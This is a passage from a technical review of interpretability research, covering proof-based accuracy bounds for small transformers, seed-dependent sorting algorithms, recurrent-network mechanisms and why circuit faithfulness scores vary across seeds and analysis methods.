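| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92 ± 0.15% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31 ± 0.87% |
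| Also treat small numbers together, at their worst case | 2²¹ | 70.2 ± 3.3% |
| The same, without a trick for combining worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9 ± 8.0% |

The second proof uses a property of attention: if the network is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on mixtures of them. The proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. That guaranteed accuracy has a standard deviation below one point across seeds, so an explanation from one network worked about equally well on the other 150.

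The proofs also worked on longer sequences, with another 151 seeds for each setting. The second proof guaranteed an average of 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty. The standard deviation grew from 1.1 to 4.0 percentage points, so the guarantee varied more between seeds on longer sequences. For twenty numbers, trying every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which no computer could finish, while the proof took less than two minutes.

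Part of the variation in the bounds between seeds reflects how well the explanation fits each network. Some of the proofs that need less computation assume that attention depends only on the size of the numbers. Networks that matched this assumption more closely had higher bounds, and for one type of proof, the closeness of the match explained 41% of the variation in the bounds.

The contrast with S5 suggests that the task and the network's design determine how far an explanation transfers. A network with a single attention head and no neurons has few ways to find the largest number, whereas one with 128 neurons can reach near-perfect accuracy whether it covers the combinations of object and place fully or only partly, and with shared or unshared numbers. Nobody has tested this interpretation by varying the design while keeping the task fixed.

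### Why a weak bound does not refute an explanation

The last two proofs in the table use the same networks and the same explanation of how they work, but one guarantees twice as much accuracy as the other because of a single algebraic trick. The simplest way to find the worst possible total of two quantities is to add the worst value of each, even if those two values never occur on the same input. The trick moves the average of one quantity into the other before taking the worst cases, which excludes many of the impossible combinations. A researcher who didn't think of it would get an accuracy bound of 35% and might wrongly blame the explanation.

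The same caution applies to the coset account's 0%, because translating an informal explanation into a calculation takes judgement, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when they turned the account into a verifier. They could not derive a guarantee from it, but the neurons still concentrate on cosets. A tight bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, while a weak one shows only that the explanation or the proof is missing something.

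Whether a proof gives a useful guarantee also depends on the quantity being bounded. Wu and colleagues tried to adapt their accuracy proof to the loss, which depends on the size of the margins as well as on which answer scores highest. Neither of their two methods gave a meaningful bound, even though the accuracy bounds for many of the same networks were close to 100%.

The time savings are also smaller than they appear. The 0.75 seconds for S5 excludes the time spent extracting the explanation from the network and the months of research needed to find it. Brute force takes 2.20 seconds and gives the exact accuracy, so nobody needs a proof to know how accurate these networks are. The proof is useful on S5 because it tests the explanation. Proofs save a useful amount of computation only when there are too many inputs to try, as with twenty numbers, and so far researchers have produced such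 proofs only for very simple tasks.

Larger networks pose a more basic problem. An explanation always ignores small irregularities in the weights, and the proof has to cover the case where these combine in the most damaging way. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine attention separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the bound became vacuous. The irregularities largely cancel in practice, but the researchers could not show this without multiplying out the matrices, which is the work the proof was meant to avoid. They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. If so, even a correct explanation of a large network might not yield a useful guarantee.

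## Does the same happen in tasks other than group arithmetic?

The small transformers that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four numbers differed little from seed to seed. The seed matters a great deal in sorting, even though the task seems similar because it amounts to repeatedly finding the next number. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* that networks with perfect accuracy split into two groups that rely on different parts of the network. Only one group can sort lists much longer than those it trained on.

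This is the cleanest test so far of the effect of the starting weights alone, because the networks in the main comparison had the same design and settings and received the same training lists in the same order.

### Two ways to sort 16 numbers

The input is a list of 16 different whole numbers from a fixed range, such as 1 to 256, followed by a separator. The network outputs the numbers from smallest to largest, one at a time, and each output becomes part of its input for the next step. If it has just output 41, it has to find the smallest number in the list that is greater than 41. One attention layer can do this by giving most of its weight to that number and copying it. Gatmiry and colleagues gave their networks two attention layers with one head each, one more layer than the task requires.

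Each network trained on about 250 million random lists. There are about 10²⁵ ways to choose 16 numbers from a range of 256, too many to test, so perfect accuracy here means only that a network makes no mistakes on random lists of 16.

The researchers removed the second attention layer from each finished network and counted how many lists it still sorted without error. Accuracy stayed at 100% in one group of seeds and fell to nearly 0% in the other. Removing the first attention layer instead made every network fail.

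They call a network that doesn't need its second attention layer a single-stage solution. Its first attention layer usually gives the most weight to the right number and some to slightly larger ones. On average, about 3.6 numbers receive more than 4% of the weight. Sometimes a wrong number receives the most weight but the output is still right, so the researchers suspect that the neurons select the answer from this shortlist. A two-stage solution needs both attention layers, and each layer's shortlist has only about 1.5 numbers.

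### Why only two-stage networks sort longer lists

When Gatmiry and colleagues tested the networks on longer lists, the two-stage ones stayed almost perfect and the single-stage ones failed, probably because the numbers in a longer list are closer together. If a list contains K different numbers from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and a fraction K/N of the gaps are exactly 1. The table gives both figures for N = 256. Its last column is an illustration, calculated by assuming evenly spaced numbers and an attention weight that falls by 10% for every unit of distance beyond the right number.

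| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Gaps of exactly 1 | Weight on the right number (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 80% |
| 32 | 7.8 | 13% | 56% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 34% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 19% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 10% |

Single-stage networks can handle a single small gap but have trouble with lists that contain many. A training list of 16 numbers contains about one gap of 1 on average, so a network that failed on those could not have perfect accuracy. Lists with many small gaps are much rarer, and the probability that a random list of 16 numbers is fully consecutive is about 2 × 10⁻²³, so the networks almost certainly never trained on one. Two-stage networks can still sort such lists, but single-stage networks can't, even at the training length. Single-stage networks improve with longer training lists, and those trained on lists of 64 numbers sorted fully consecutive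 lists without error. However, training on longer lists also made both kinds of network worse at jumping across large gaps.

Two-stage networks can handle crowding because their attention layers specialise. Most of them can still find the next number without the second attention layer if that number is only one higher, but they need the layer if the number is much higher. Gatmiry and colleagues checked this on 23 two-stage networks by making one attention layer at a time attend to a wrong number and recording how often the network then output that number. Redirecting the first layer, along the path that bypasses the second, had an effect that varied widely between seeds at a gap of 1. This effect had almost disappeared by a gap of 20, while redirecting the second layer nearly always changed the output.

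At medium gaps, the first layer seems to set a rough upper limit, and the second seems to search between the current number and that limit. To test this, the researchers forced the first layer to attend to various higher numbers just after a network had output 250. The number the second layer weighted most usually lay between 250 and the forced number, and rose with the forced number until levelling off at about 300. At typical gaps, the second layer gives the most weight to the right number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

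This account applies to networks with one head per layer. In one setting with two heads per layer, every seed produced a single-stage network, and all of these networks sorted long lists. Networks with a single attention layer and two heads also sorted long lists. A researcher who knew only the one-head results might wrongly conclude that sorting long lists takes two stages.

### What tips a network towards one solution

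The starting weights are random numbers centred on zero, and their standard deviation, σ, sets their typical size. With σ = 0.01 in both layers and numbers from 1 to 128, 26 of 100 seeds gave two-stage networks. Raising σ to 0.013 in the second layer made all 100 two-stage, while raising it to 0.012 in the first layer made all 100 single-stage. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger starting weights learns sooner because it receives larger corrections early in training. If the first layer solves the task before the second has learned anything, little error remains to train the second.

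Changing σ in both layers together has a less regular effect. With very small starting weights, networks learned each solution about half the time, and with very large ones, almost all networks were single-stage. In between, the more common solution changed from one value of σ to another.

The task and the network's width also affect how often each solution appears. Nearly all seeds were single-stage when the numbers came from 1 to 64, and most were two-stage when they came from 1 to 512. With a range of 256, every network was two-stage when its vectors had 32 values (a width of 32), and none was at a width of 80. The two solutions were equally common at a width of about 61. The researchers think a network comes to use its second layer when the task is hard relative to its capacity. Someone who trained many seeds at only one width, either 32 or 80, would see no variation, and which algorithm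 they described would depend on the width they chose.

Deeper networks can differ in more ways. Among 50 four-layer networks with equal σ throughout, each needed two, three or all four attention layers. Halving σ in every layer after the first produced 14 networks that needed only the first. As before, the networks that needed a single attention layer failed on long lists and the others succeeded. But the division of labour by gap size did not carry over neatly to the deeper networks, and the researchers did not work out how networks that use three or four layers sort.

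### What the split means for ablation scores

Suppose someone proposes that the first attention layer is enough to sort the list and the second does nothing useful. A sensible test is to delete the second attention layer and count the correctly sorted lists. Among the 100 baseline networks, this explanation would score about 100% on the 74 single-stage networks and about 0% on the other 26. Both scores would be correct, because the explanation is fully faithful to the 74 and false for the 26. A researcher who tried three seeds would have about a 40% chance of seeing only single-stage networks. The average score across all 100 networks would be about 74%, which is far from the score of any individual network.

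A score near 0 is also easy to misread, because the test counts a list as wrong if a single number is wrong. A network that still got 90% of the numbers right, with its errors scattered at random, would sort only 19% of the lists. Most two-stage networks can find the next number across a gap of 1 without their second attention layer, but the whole-list score doesn't show this. In a set of 40 networks, Gatmiry and colleagues classified 15 as two-stage when the criterion was sorting hardly any lists correctly after the ablation, but 17 when it was getting fewer than 90% of the individual numbers right.

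Networks in the same solution class can still differ in detail. In 12 of those 17 networks, later parts of the network use the output of the first layer of neurons, and the last step no longer needs it directly. Deleting it just before that step left at least 91% of the outputs unchanged. In the other five, the same deletion left only 2 to 47% unchanged. An explanation of how information flows through one of the 12 would therefore fail on five networks with the same label. (Four of those five had the widest range of numbers, up to 1,024, so the seed may not be the only cause.)

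### Finding the minimum and making change

Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same design on two related tasks. In the first, the network outputs only the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, and numbers may repeat. Different seeds again produced both single-stage and two-stage networks, but here the single-stage ones did better on longer lists.

The two kinds make different mistakes. Two-stage networks fail when many numbers lie just above the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. Single-stage networks handle those lists better but have more trouble with repeated numbers. One possible reason is that copies of a wrong number add up. Attention turns scores into weights by exponentiating them, so if the minimum has score s₁ and each of n copies of the next number has score s₂, the minimum outweighs the copies together only if

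s₁ − s₂ > ln n

Ten copies require a lead of 2.3 and a hundred require 4.6. The researchers suggest that a second attention layer helps produce such leads. Whether a network will work on longer lists depends on which of its weaknesses those lists expose, so we can't tell just from knowing that it uses both attention layers.

The other task is making change. Given a set of coins and a target amount, the network repeatedly subtracts the largest coin that fits and outputs what remains. With coins of 1, 5, 12 and 25 and a target of 42, the right output is 17, 5, 0. The networks were trained on sets of eight coins. Without the second attention layer, some kept nearly all of their accuracy, some lost nearly all of it, and many fell in between, so this time there were not two clean groups. Networks that relied more on the second layer tended to do better with larger sets, but the link was weaker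 than in sorting. Reliance on the second layer is a matter of degree here, so a label such as "two-stage" loses information.

For both tasks, the researchers chose a σ at which the two kinds of solution occurred about equally often. The experiments show that both kinds can arise, but the proportions are a poor guide to how often each would appear under ordinary settings.

### Counting and addition over hundreds of seeds

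Networks trained on other tasks show a similar split in how well they handle longer inputs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers of many sizes on counting and on ordinary addition, with hundreds of seeds. The addition networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40 digits. At many sizes, the accuracies formed a high cluster and a low cluster, with few networks in between. Single-layer networks were perfect at the lengths they had trained on but never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. In deeper networks, success depended on the seed and generally became more likely as size increased.

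A score that marks a whole sum wrong for one wrong digit can create such clusters artificially. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst digit of each sum, and the clusters remained. On the counting task, average accuracy fell over some size ranges because fewer runs succeeded; the successful runs did not get worse.

These results are weaker evidence about algorithms than the sorting experiments. The researchers measured the networks' outputs, not how the networks computed them, so a successful and a failed network might use the same procedure with different precision. Their seeds also changed the starting weights and the order of the training examples together.

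The same team tried a much larger network, the smallest version of the open language model Qwen2.5, which has half a billion weights. Training it from scratch many times would cost too much, so they replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, using 80 seeds, and trained the whole model further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions, most seeds scored near 0 because the model did not give answers in the required format. With 10%, one cluster of seeds stayed near 0 and another reached at least 25%, the rate for guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 seeds scored around or above that rate. A version three times the size reached that level with only 10%. The seed can determine whether a sizeable language model acquires a simple skill, but only within a narrow range of conditions.

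### Recurrent networks: several mechanisms or one

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time, each time updating a list of numbers called its internal state. Researchers usually explain such networks by describing how the state moves. It may settle at a fixed point, circle a closed loop called a limit cycle, or pass through the required values on its way elsewhere. Jarne and Laje (2019), in *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, reported that small recurrent networks solve the same task with different dynamics.

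Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed how this happens in a network with two neurons and four adjustable weights. The state starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) after ten units of time. They trained the network from 10,000 random sets of initial weights. Some of the resulting networks come to rest near the target, some circle past it, and others pass through it and then decay to zero. All of these count as correct because the task constrains the state at only one moment.

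They then trained 400 networks on each of three harder tasks, and developed a method that reduces a network's dynamics to a small diagram of states and transitions. Each task produced only a few different diagrams. In one task, the network has to compare the strengths of two pulses separated by a delay. Some networks store the first pulse by holding the state almost still, and others by letting it circle. Both kinds are accurate on the delays and strengths used in training, but with stronger pulses and longer delays the output of a circling network can start to oscillate. In another task, the network receives two pulses and has to respond after the second with a delay equal to the time between them. If the second pulse takes long enough to arrive, some networks respond before it does.

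The 400 networks came in four sizes, from 20 to 50 neurons, so the seed did not cause every difference among them. But Turner and colleagues also found different mechanisms in networks with identical settings. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) reports that small changes in the set-up can also change the mechanism. Its networks remembered a signal using either slow points or limit cycles, depending on the learning rate and on details of the task, such as whether a trial continued after the response.

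On other tasks, separately trained networks converge on nearly the same solution. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained networks to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue indicated, using ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. All 40 networks stored the running total as a position along a line of almost fixed points, with one line for each cue. A linear formula could predict one network's activity from another's almost perfectly. *KPFlow* (2025), which calls the same phenomenon "dynamic collapse", finds that gradient descent changes a network's dynamics along only a few dimensions, whatever the scale of its starting weights.

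This agreement does not mean that the task has only one solution. When Qian and Pehlevan penalised new networks for activity that could predict the first network's, training found networks that solved the task with oscillations instead. Standard training had not produced any of these. In a second study, *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026), they analyse a simpler case, a linear network that must output a number it received τ units of time earlier. If b holds the input weights, W the connections between neurons and c the output weights, the network is correct whenever

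cᵀ e^((W − I)τ) b = 1

where I is the identity matrix. This is a single equation for a large number of weights, so a vast range of networks satisfies it. One option is to keep the number in a single direction of the state, where it fades very slowly. Another is to pass it along a chain of neurons that amplifies it just before the output is due. The chain keeps total activity low but needs large weights. Gradient descent from small starting weights favours small weights, so under the paper's assumptions it finds the single slow direction. Networks trained this way resemble one another because they share a training method, and a different method could lead elsewhere.

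Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) report a mixed result in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*. They trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms, from slow (4–7 cycles per second) to fast (30–50), and let each neuron learn its own speed of response. Some features appeared in all or nearly all runs. The slowest rhythm involved many neurons, in a pattern largely distinct from those of the other rhythms, while the two fastest depended on a few quick neurons. Freezing the quickest 10% of neurons at their average activity removed both fast rhythms in the typical network, whereas freezing the slowest 10% left 96% of the fastest rhythm's power.

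The way the networks switched rhythms was less consistent. They could activate different neurons, shift the average activity of the whole network, or change the timing between neurons so that their oscillations cancelled or reinforced each other. The mix varied between runs, with the correlation between the neurons' amplitudes in the two fastest rhythms ranging from 0.46 to 0.92. The researchers examined the shift in average activity most closely in just one network, which they chose because its two fastest rhythms shared many neurons, so that analysis doesn't show how common the mechanism is.

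### What raises or lowers the variation

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, made the broadest attempt to find out what controls these differences. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, with 50 seeds per condition, and stopped training each network when its error fell to a set level. They then compared the networks' dynamics, their weights (after matching the neurons as well as possible) and their errors on longer trials. One factor they varied was feature learning, the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal activity instead of relying on its initial random patterns.

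| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Stronger feature learning | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Larger network | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Penalty for complex or dense weights | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Huang and Rajan (2026) explain in a summary with the same title that widening a network usually weakens feature learning, which makes the dynamics more varied. They found that larger networks agree more only when the training is adjusted to keep feature learning constant.

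The sorting experiments show that variation between seeds need not fall steadily as a task gets harder, although it makes sense that a harder task leaves fewer workable dynamics. As a wider range of numbers made sorting harder, the networks went from nearly all single-stage to mostly two-stage. Variation was low at the easy end, rose in the middle, and would fall again once all seeds were two-stage. Increasing the networks' width shifted them the other way. The language model experiment showed a similar pattern, with two clusters at 10% questions but not at 5% or above 20%. The seed seems to matter most near a boundary between settings that each favour one outcome, which may also be true of Clocks and Pizzas.

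The measure used by Huang and colleagues averages the distance between all pairs of networks, so it cannot show such a boundary. A lower average could mean that two groups have merged, or that both remain and one has become rare. The measure also does not count the mechanisms.

The number of seeds also limits any finding that all networks learn the same solution. If all 40 networks in a study do so, another solution could still occur in up to about 7% of runs (at 95% confidence). Qian and Pehlevan's 40 networks included only ten at each scale of starting weights. Most of the evidence for distinct mechanisms also comes from networks with at most a few hundred neurons, on tasks that researchers chose because they could analyse them. Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether the starting weights determine which algorithm a network learns in the same way in larger models trained on natural data.

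## Why can a faithfulness score validated on one network mislead on another?

Deleting the second attention layer gave opposite scores on different sorting networks, and both scores were correct because the networks had learned different algorithms. But a score can also be low on a network that has learned the same algorithm as the original, or high on one that hasn't. This can happen because the score relies on details specific to the network it was designed on, because several explanations can score well, or because the result depends on how the researcher ran the analysis.

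### Scores that contain facts about one network

Nanda and colleagues designed two scores to follow their main network through training. The network first memorised its training sums, then much later suddenly began to answer new ones correctly, a pattern known as grokking. The researchers wanted to know whether the general method appeared at that moment or had been forming for some time.

Restricted loss measures how well the network does with its key frequencies alone. With modulus 113, the logits are a sum of 12,769 waves in a and b. The researcher keeps the constant term and the 20 waves that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) for the five key frequencies, sets the rest to zero and computes the loss.

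Excluded loss does the reverse. It removes only the key frequencies and measures the loss on the training sums. Removing these five frequencies ruins the general method but does little harm to memorised answers, which should be spread thinly over many frequencies. In the main network, excluded loss began to rise and restricted loss began to fall after about 1,400 training steps. The loss on new sums did not drop until about step 9,400, so the general method had formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers.

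Both scores need the list of key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as the usual practice, in which researchers analyse the mechanism at the end of training, turn the analysis into a score, and apply it to earlier versions of the same network. This is reasonable within one run, but the list is usually wrong for a network trained from another seed.

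When p = 59, there are 29 available frequencies. If each network uses three of them, chosen uniformly at random, then 2,600 of the 3,654 possible choices for a second network share no frequency with the first.

| Frequencies shared with the first network | Ways to choose | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,600 | 71.2% |
| One | 975 | 26.7% |
| Two | 78 | 2.1% |
| All three | 1 | 0.03% |

If the networks share no frequency, restricting the second network to the first network's frequencies leaves nothing that depends on the inputs. The restricted loss is ln 59 = 4.08, the same as for guessing, and the excluded loss stays near zero, so both scores wrongly count against the explanation. Sharing one frequency helps little, because in an ideal Clock the closest wrong answer's logit would be 99.4% as high as the right answer's.

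The assumption of random choice is realistic. Nanda and colleagues list the key frequencies of five networks for each of three moduli, which gives 30 pairs of networks trained with the same settings. The number of pairs with nothing in common is close to what chance predicts for lists of those lengths:

| Modulus | Pairs that share no frequency | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 6 of 10 | 6.5 |
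| 109 | 7 of 10 | 7.0 |
| 113 | 7 of 10 | 7.4 |

The timing of grokking also differs between runs. All five networks with modulus 113 finished memorising by about step 1,400, but the later phases began at different times. A rule such as "the general method is complete by step 9,400" would therefore describe the main network and may not hold for the others.

Refitting the list of frequencies for each network removes the false failures, but it also makes the test easier to pass. Nanda and colleagues chose each list by looking for the frequencies that stand out in the weights between the neurons and the logits. Across all their experiments, the lists had between two and nine frequencies, and the definition of restricted loss doesn't limit their length.

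If the list included all 56 frequencies, every accurate network would pass. Keeping every wave in a + b averages the logits over all pairs with the same sum. If the right answer has the highest logit for each of those pairs, it also has the highest average. The loss over the full set of sums can't rise, because it is convex in the logits. Even a network that had memorised all 12,769 answers would get a perfect result, so a low restricted loss is informative only if the list is short.

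Researchers can limit this freedom by fixing the method for finding frequencies and the maximum length of the list before they look at the held-out networks. They can also score random lists of the same length for comparison. But a fixed method can still fail. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports a restricted loss of 0.71 for networks trained on modular subtraction, compared with about 0.00000005 for addition. Some unlisted frequencies still mattered once the other unlisted ones were removed. The list may have been too short, or subtraction may not rely on a few frequencies the way addition does, and restricted loss alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

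Nanda and colleagues also mention a version of excluded loss that needs no list of key frequencies. It deletes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the highest resulting loss. Its curves looked much like those of the original version. This version works on any seed without refitting, but it tests less, because a high value shows only that the network depends on at least one frequency, not that a handful are enough.

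The loosely calibrated cut-offs for Clocks and Pizzas have a similar weakness, since their reference values came from just two networks.

### Scores that many explanations can pass

Refitting can't help if contradictory explanations can all score well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in networks so small that they could try a vast number of explanations. Their first example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

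They first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron outputs the sum of the two inputs, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any value above 0 as "on", but an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on". Each choice then has to fit the neurons in the next layer, which rules out some combinations. On average, 535.8 interpretations per circuit survived, or 45,543 in total.

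The researchers also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that might carry it out. To test a match, they changed an intermediate step of the algorithm to the value it would have on another input, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the algorithm and the network gave the same output. They tried only two algorithms for XOR. Both passed perfectly, under a total of 159 different assignments of steps to neurons.

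These counts exaggerate the disagreement because Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in a different set of neurons as a different explanation. Most of the 159 assignments therefore differ only in location. For comparisons between seeds, it matters more that two different algorithms both got a perfect score on the same network. A researcher who tested only one of them could not have learned from its score that the other existed.

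The problem grew with network size. Across networks trained from different seeds, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of assignments from 8 to 3,700. (These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing.) No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

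A perfect score on one network is therefore weak evidence about the next. If the explanation fails on the second network, that network may have learned a different algorithm, or both networks may use the same algorithm and the explanation was wrong about the first one too. Passing on both networks doesn't show that the explanation is right, because a rival explanation might also pass on both. Similarly, most of the evidence for matrix multiplication in the permutation networks fitted an account based on cosets equally well.

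Two explanations that agree on every test of one network can make different predictions about a network trained from another seed. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. That is fair for a single network, but it doesn't extend to networks trained from other seeds.

In these experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues think stricter criteria are more promising, such as requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and to justify leaving parts out, though an explanation that is useful but approximate may fail them. Researchers can also look for an intervention for which two explanations predict different results, but they must first have thought of the rival explanation, and each rival needs its own experiment.

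In language models, a single circuit can also pass a faithfulness test by combining several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits in a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. One task was addition. In the other, the model reads which object is in which box and then must name the object in one of them. The researchers kept the 5% of the model's connections that seemed most important and scored how well these reproduced its behaviour, from 0 (no better than having no circuit) to 1 (a full match).

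| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks hardly work on each other's examples, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. Of its connections, 28% appear in both of the other circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. Someone who saw only the mixture circuit's scores might conclude that the model has one mechanism for both tasks.

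The same can happen within a task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants across three models. The variants differed in, for example, word order or the number of boxes. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs, neither did. They suggest grouping examples by which connections matter for each one before searching for circuits. This mostly separated the variants in the seven clearest cases. For the other pairs, it did not consistently reveal more structure than splitting the examples at random.

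### Scores that vary with the analysis

The score can change with the ablation method even if the network and the explanation stay the same. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed this for a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early language model. The circuit is supposed to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" with "Ann". Researchers score it by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring what share of the right name's lead over the wrong name remains.

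The original study had reported a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues varied whether they ablated whole components or single connections, whether they replaced a value with its average or with the value from another sentence, and whether they did this at every word or only at the words the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same method.

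The order of averaging can also change the score. Suppose the full model's leads on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's leads are 3 and 1. The average lead falls from 2.25 to 2, which gives a score of 89%. But if we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 138%. This second method also gave substantially higher scores on the GPT-2 circuit.

Often no single ablation method is correct, because the choice of method helps define what the circuit has to do. Replacing a value with zero destroys all the information in it, while replacing it with the value from another sentence preserves whatever the two sentences share, such as word positions. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, where a connection that carries only positions is part of the circuit under the first method but not the second. An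 earlier study had defined the correct circuit by replacing values with zero, but the circuit-finding algorithms it tested used values from other inputs, so they seemed to make mistakes. Once the methods matched, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

The choice of examples also affects which circuit a researcher finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on GPT-2 and two small Llama models. They averaged each connection's effect over many inputs and kept the strongest connections. In GPT-2, even exact measurements of a connection's effect had a standard deviation of about half their mean. With a common, faster approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

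To see how much the choice of examples affects the circuit found, researchers drew 100 new sets of examples from the original set, allowing repeats (bootstrapping), and searched the same model for a circuit each time. On average, two circuits shared 56% of their combined connections. If two circuits with that overlap are the same size, each lacks more than a quarter of the other's connections.

Changing the search settings had an even larger effect. In one Llama model, two versions of the method produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections for the task of completing a date with a later year. Their error rates were 19% and 20%, but they shared only three connections, based on the overlap that Méloux and colleagues report. A researcher who used one version on one network and the other version on a second network might wrongly attribute the difference between the circuits to training.

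This instability does not prove that the network has several equally good explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that some of it may come from having too few examples or from errors in the approximation, both of which better methods could reduce. But no amount of data would solve the problem of having several valid explanations.

The score of a fixed circuit also depends on the test examples. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, the middle half of the scores for individual sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points. If scores were normally distributed with that spread, the average over 200 sentences would have a margin of error of about five points, so a four-point drop on the next network could come from using different test sentences alone. Rai and colleagues guard against this by bootstrapping their test sets to estimate a noise floor, the amount a score can vary when the circuit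 and model stay the same. They count a circuit as failing on another variant only if the shortfall exceeds the noise floors of both variants.

When comparing seeds, we can fix the method in advance, repeat the analysis on each network, and subtract the variance between repeats from the variance in scores across networks. Suppose the scores of separately trained networks, each analysed once, have a standard deviation of 6 points, and repeated analyses of one network have a standard deviation of 5. If the two sources of variation are independent, differences between the networks contribute √(36 − 25), or about 3.3 points. Without the repeats, we would have overestimated this contribution by almost a factor of two.

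Repeating the analysis takes a lot of computation, since bootstrapping 100 times on each of 20 networks requires 2,000 searches. Using only one ablation method also limits the conclusion to that method, and some parts of the method still have to change between networks. If the researcher replaces values with their averages, those averages have to come from the network being tested, because another network's averages would be meaningless there.

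### Which seed changed?

Most of these steps have their own random seeds, so "stable across seeds" can mean quite different things.

| What the seed controls | What the researcher repeats | What agreement shows |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights, data split or batch order | Training | Separately trained networks give similar results |
| Examples used to find a circuit | The search | The circuit does not depend on a few examples |
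| Examples used to test a circuit | The scoring | The score is precise |
| Random noise used in an ablation | The intervention | The result does not depend on one draw of noise |

Only the first row concerns other trained networks. The others can all show perfect agreement when only one network has ever existed.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) illustrates how much the lower rows can establish. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues run a circuit search on many random selections of the examples. They keep a component if nearly all the searches include it, reject it if nearly all leave it out, and otherwise make no decision. They prove that, with high confidence, the decisions they do make would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the examples. For instance, if each search drops 90% of the examples at random and a decision needs more than 95% agreement, their formula guarantees stability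 against any five additions, removals or replacements.

This improves on a single search. In language tasks, the certified circuits used up to 80% fewer connections than the standard ones and were at least as accurate. But the method requires many searches and leaves some components undecided.

However, the guarantee is about the examples, and the network stays fixed. Anani and colleagues also check whether their circuits agree when "rediscovered" across random seeds, but they repeat only the search for a circuit, without retraining the network. A newly trained GPT-2 could have a different circuit that is just as stable under the same test. Checking this would require retraining the model from several seeds and certifying a circuit in each trained network.

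## How can agreement between separately trained networks be measured?

A consistency score compares separately trained networks with each other rather than with an explanation, so two networks can score highly even if nobody understands either. Choosing what to compare is difficult. Networks that follow the same procedure can still differ in detail, and the measure has to ignore those differences without counting any two networks that give the right answers as agreeing.

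### Comparing neurons and connections one by one

Because the order of neurons is arbitrary, researchers who compare two networks neuron by neuron first pair the neurons whose values correlate most strongly over the same inputs. But pairing only works if both networks contain the same kinds of neuron. In modular addition, a neuron with frequency 42 has no match in a network that doesn't use that frequency, so the measured agreement will be low even if both networks add in the same way.

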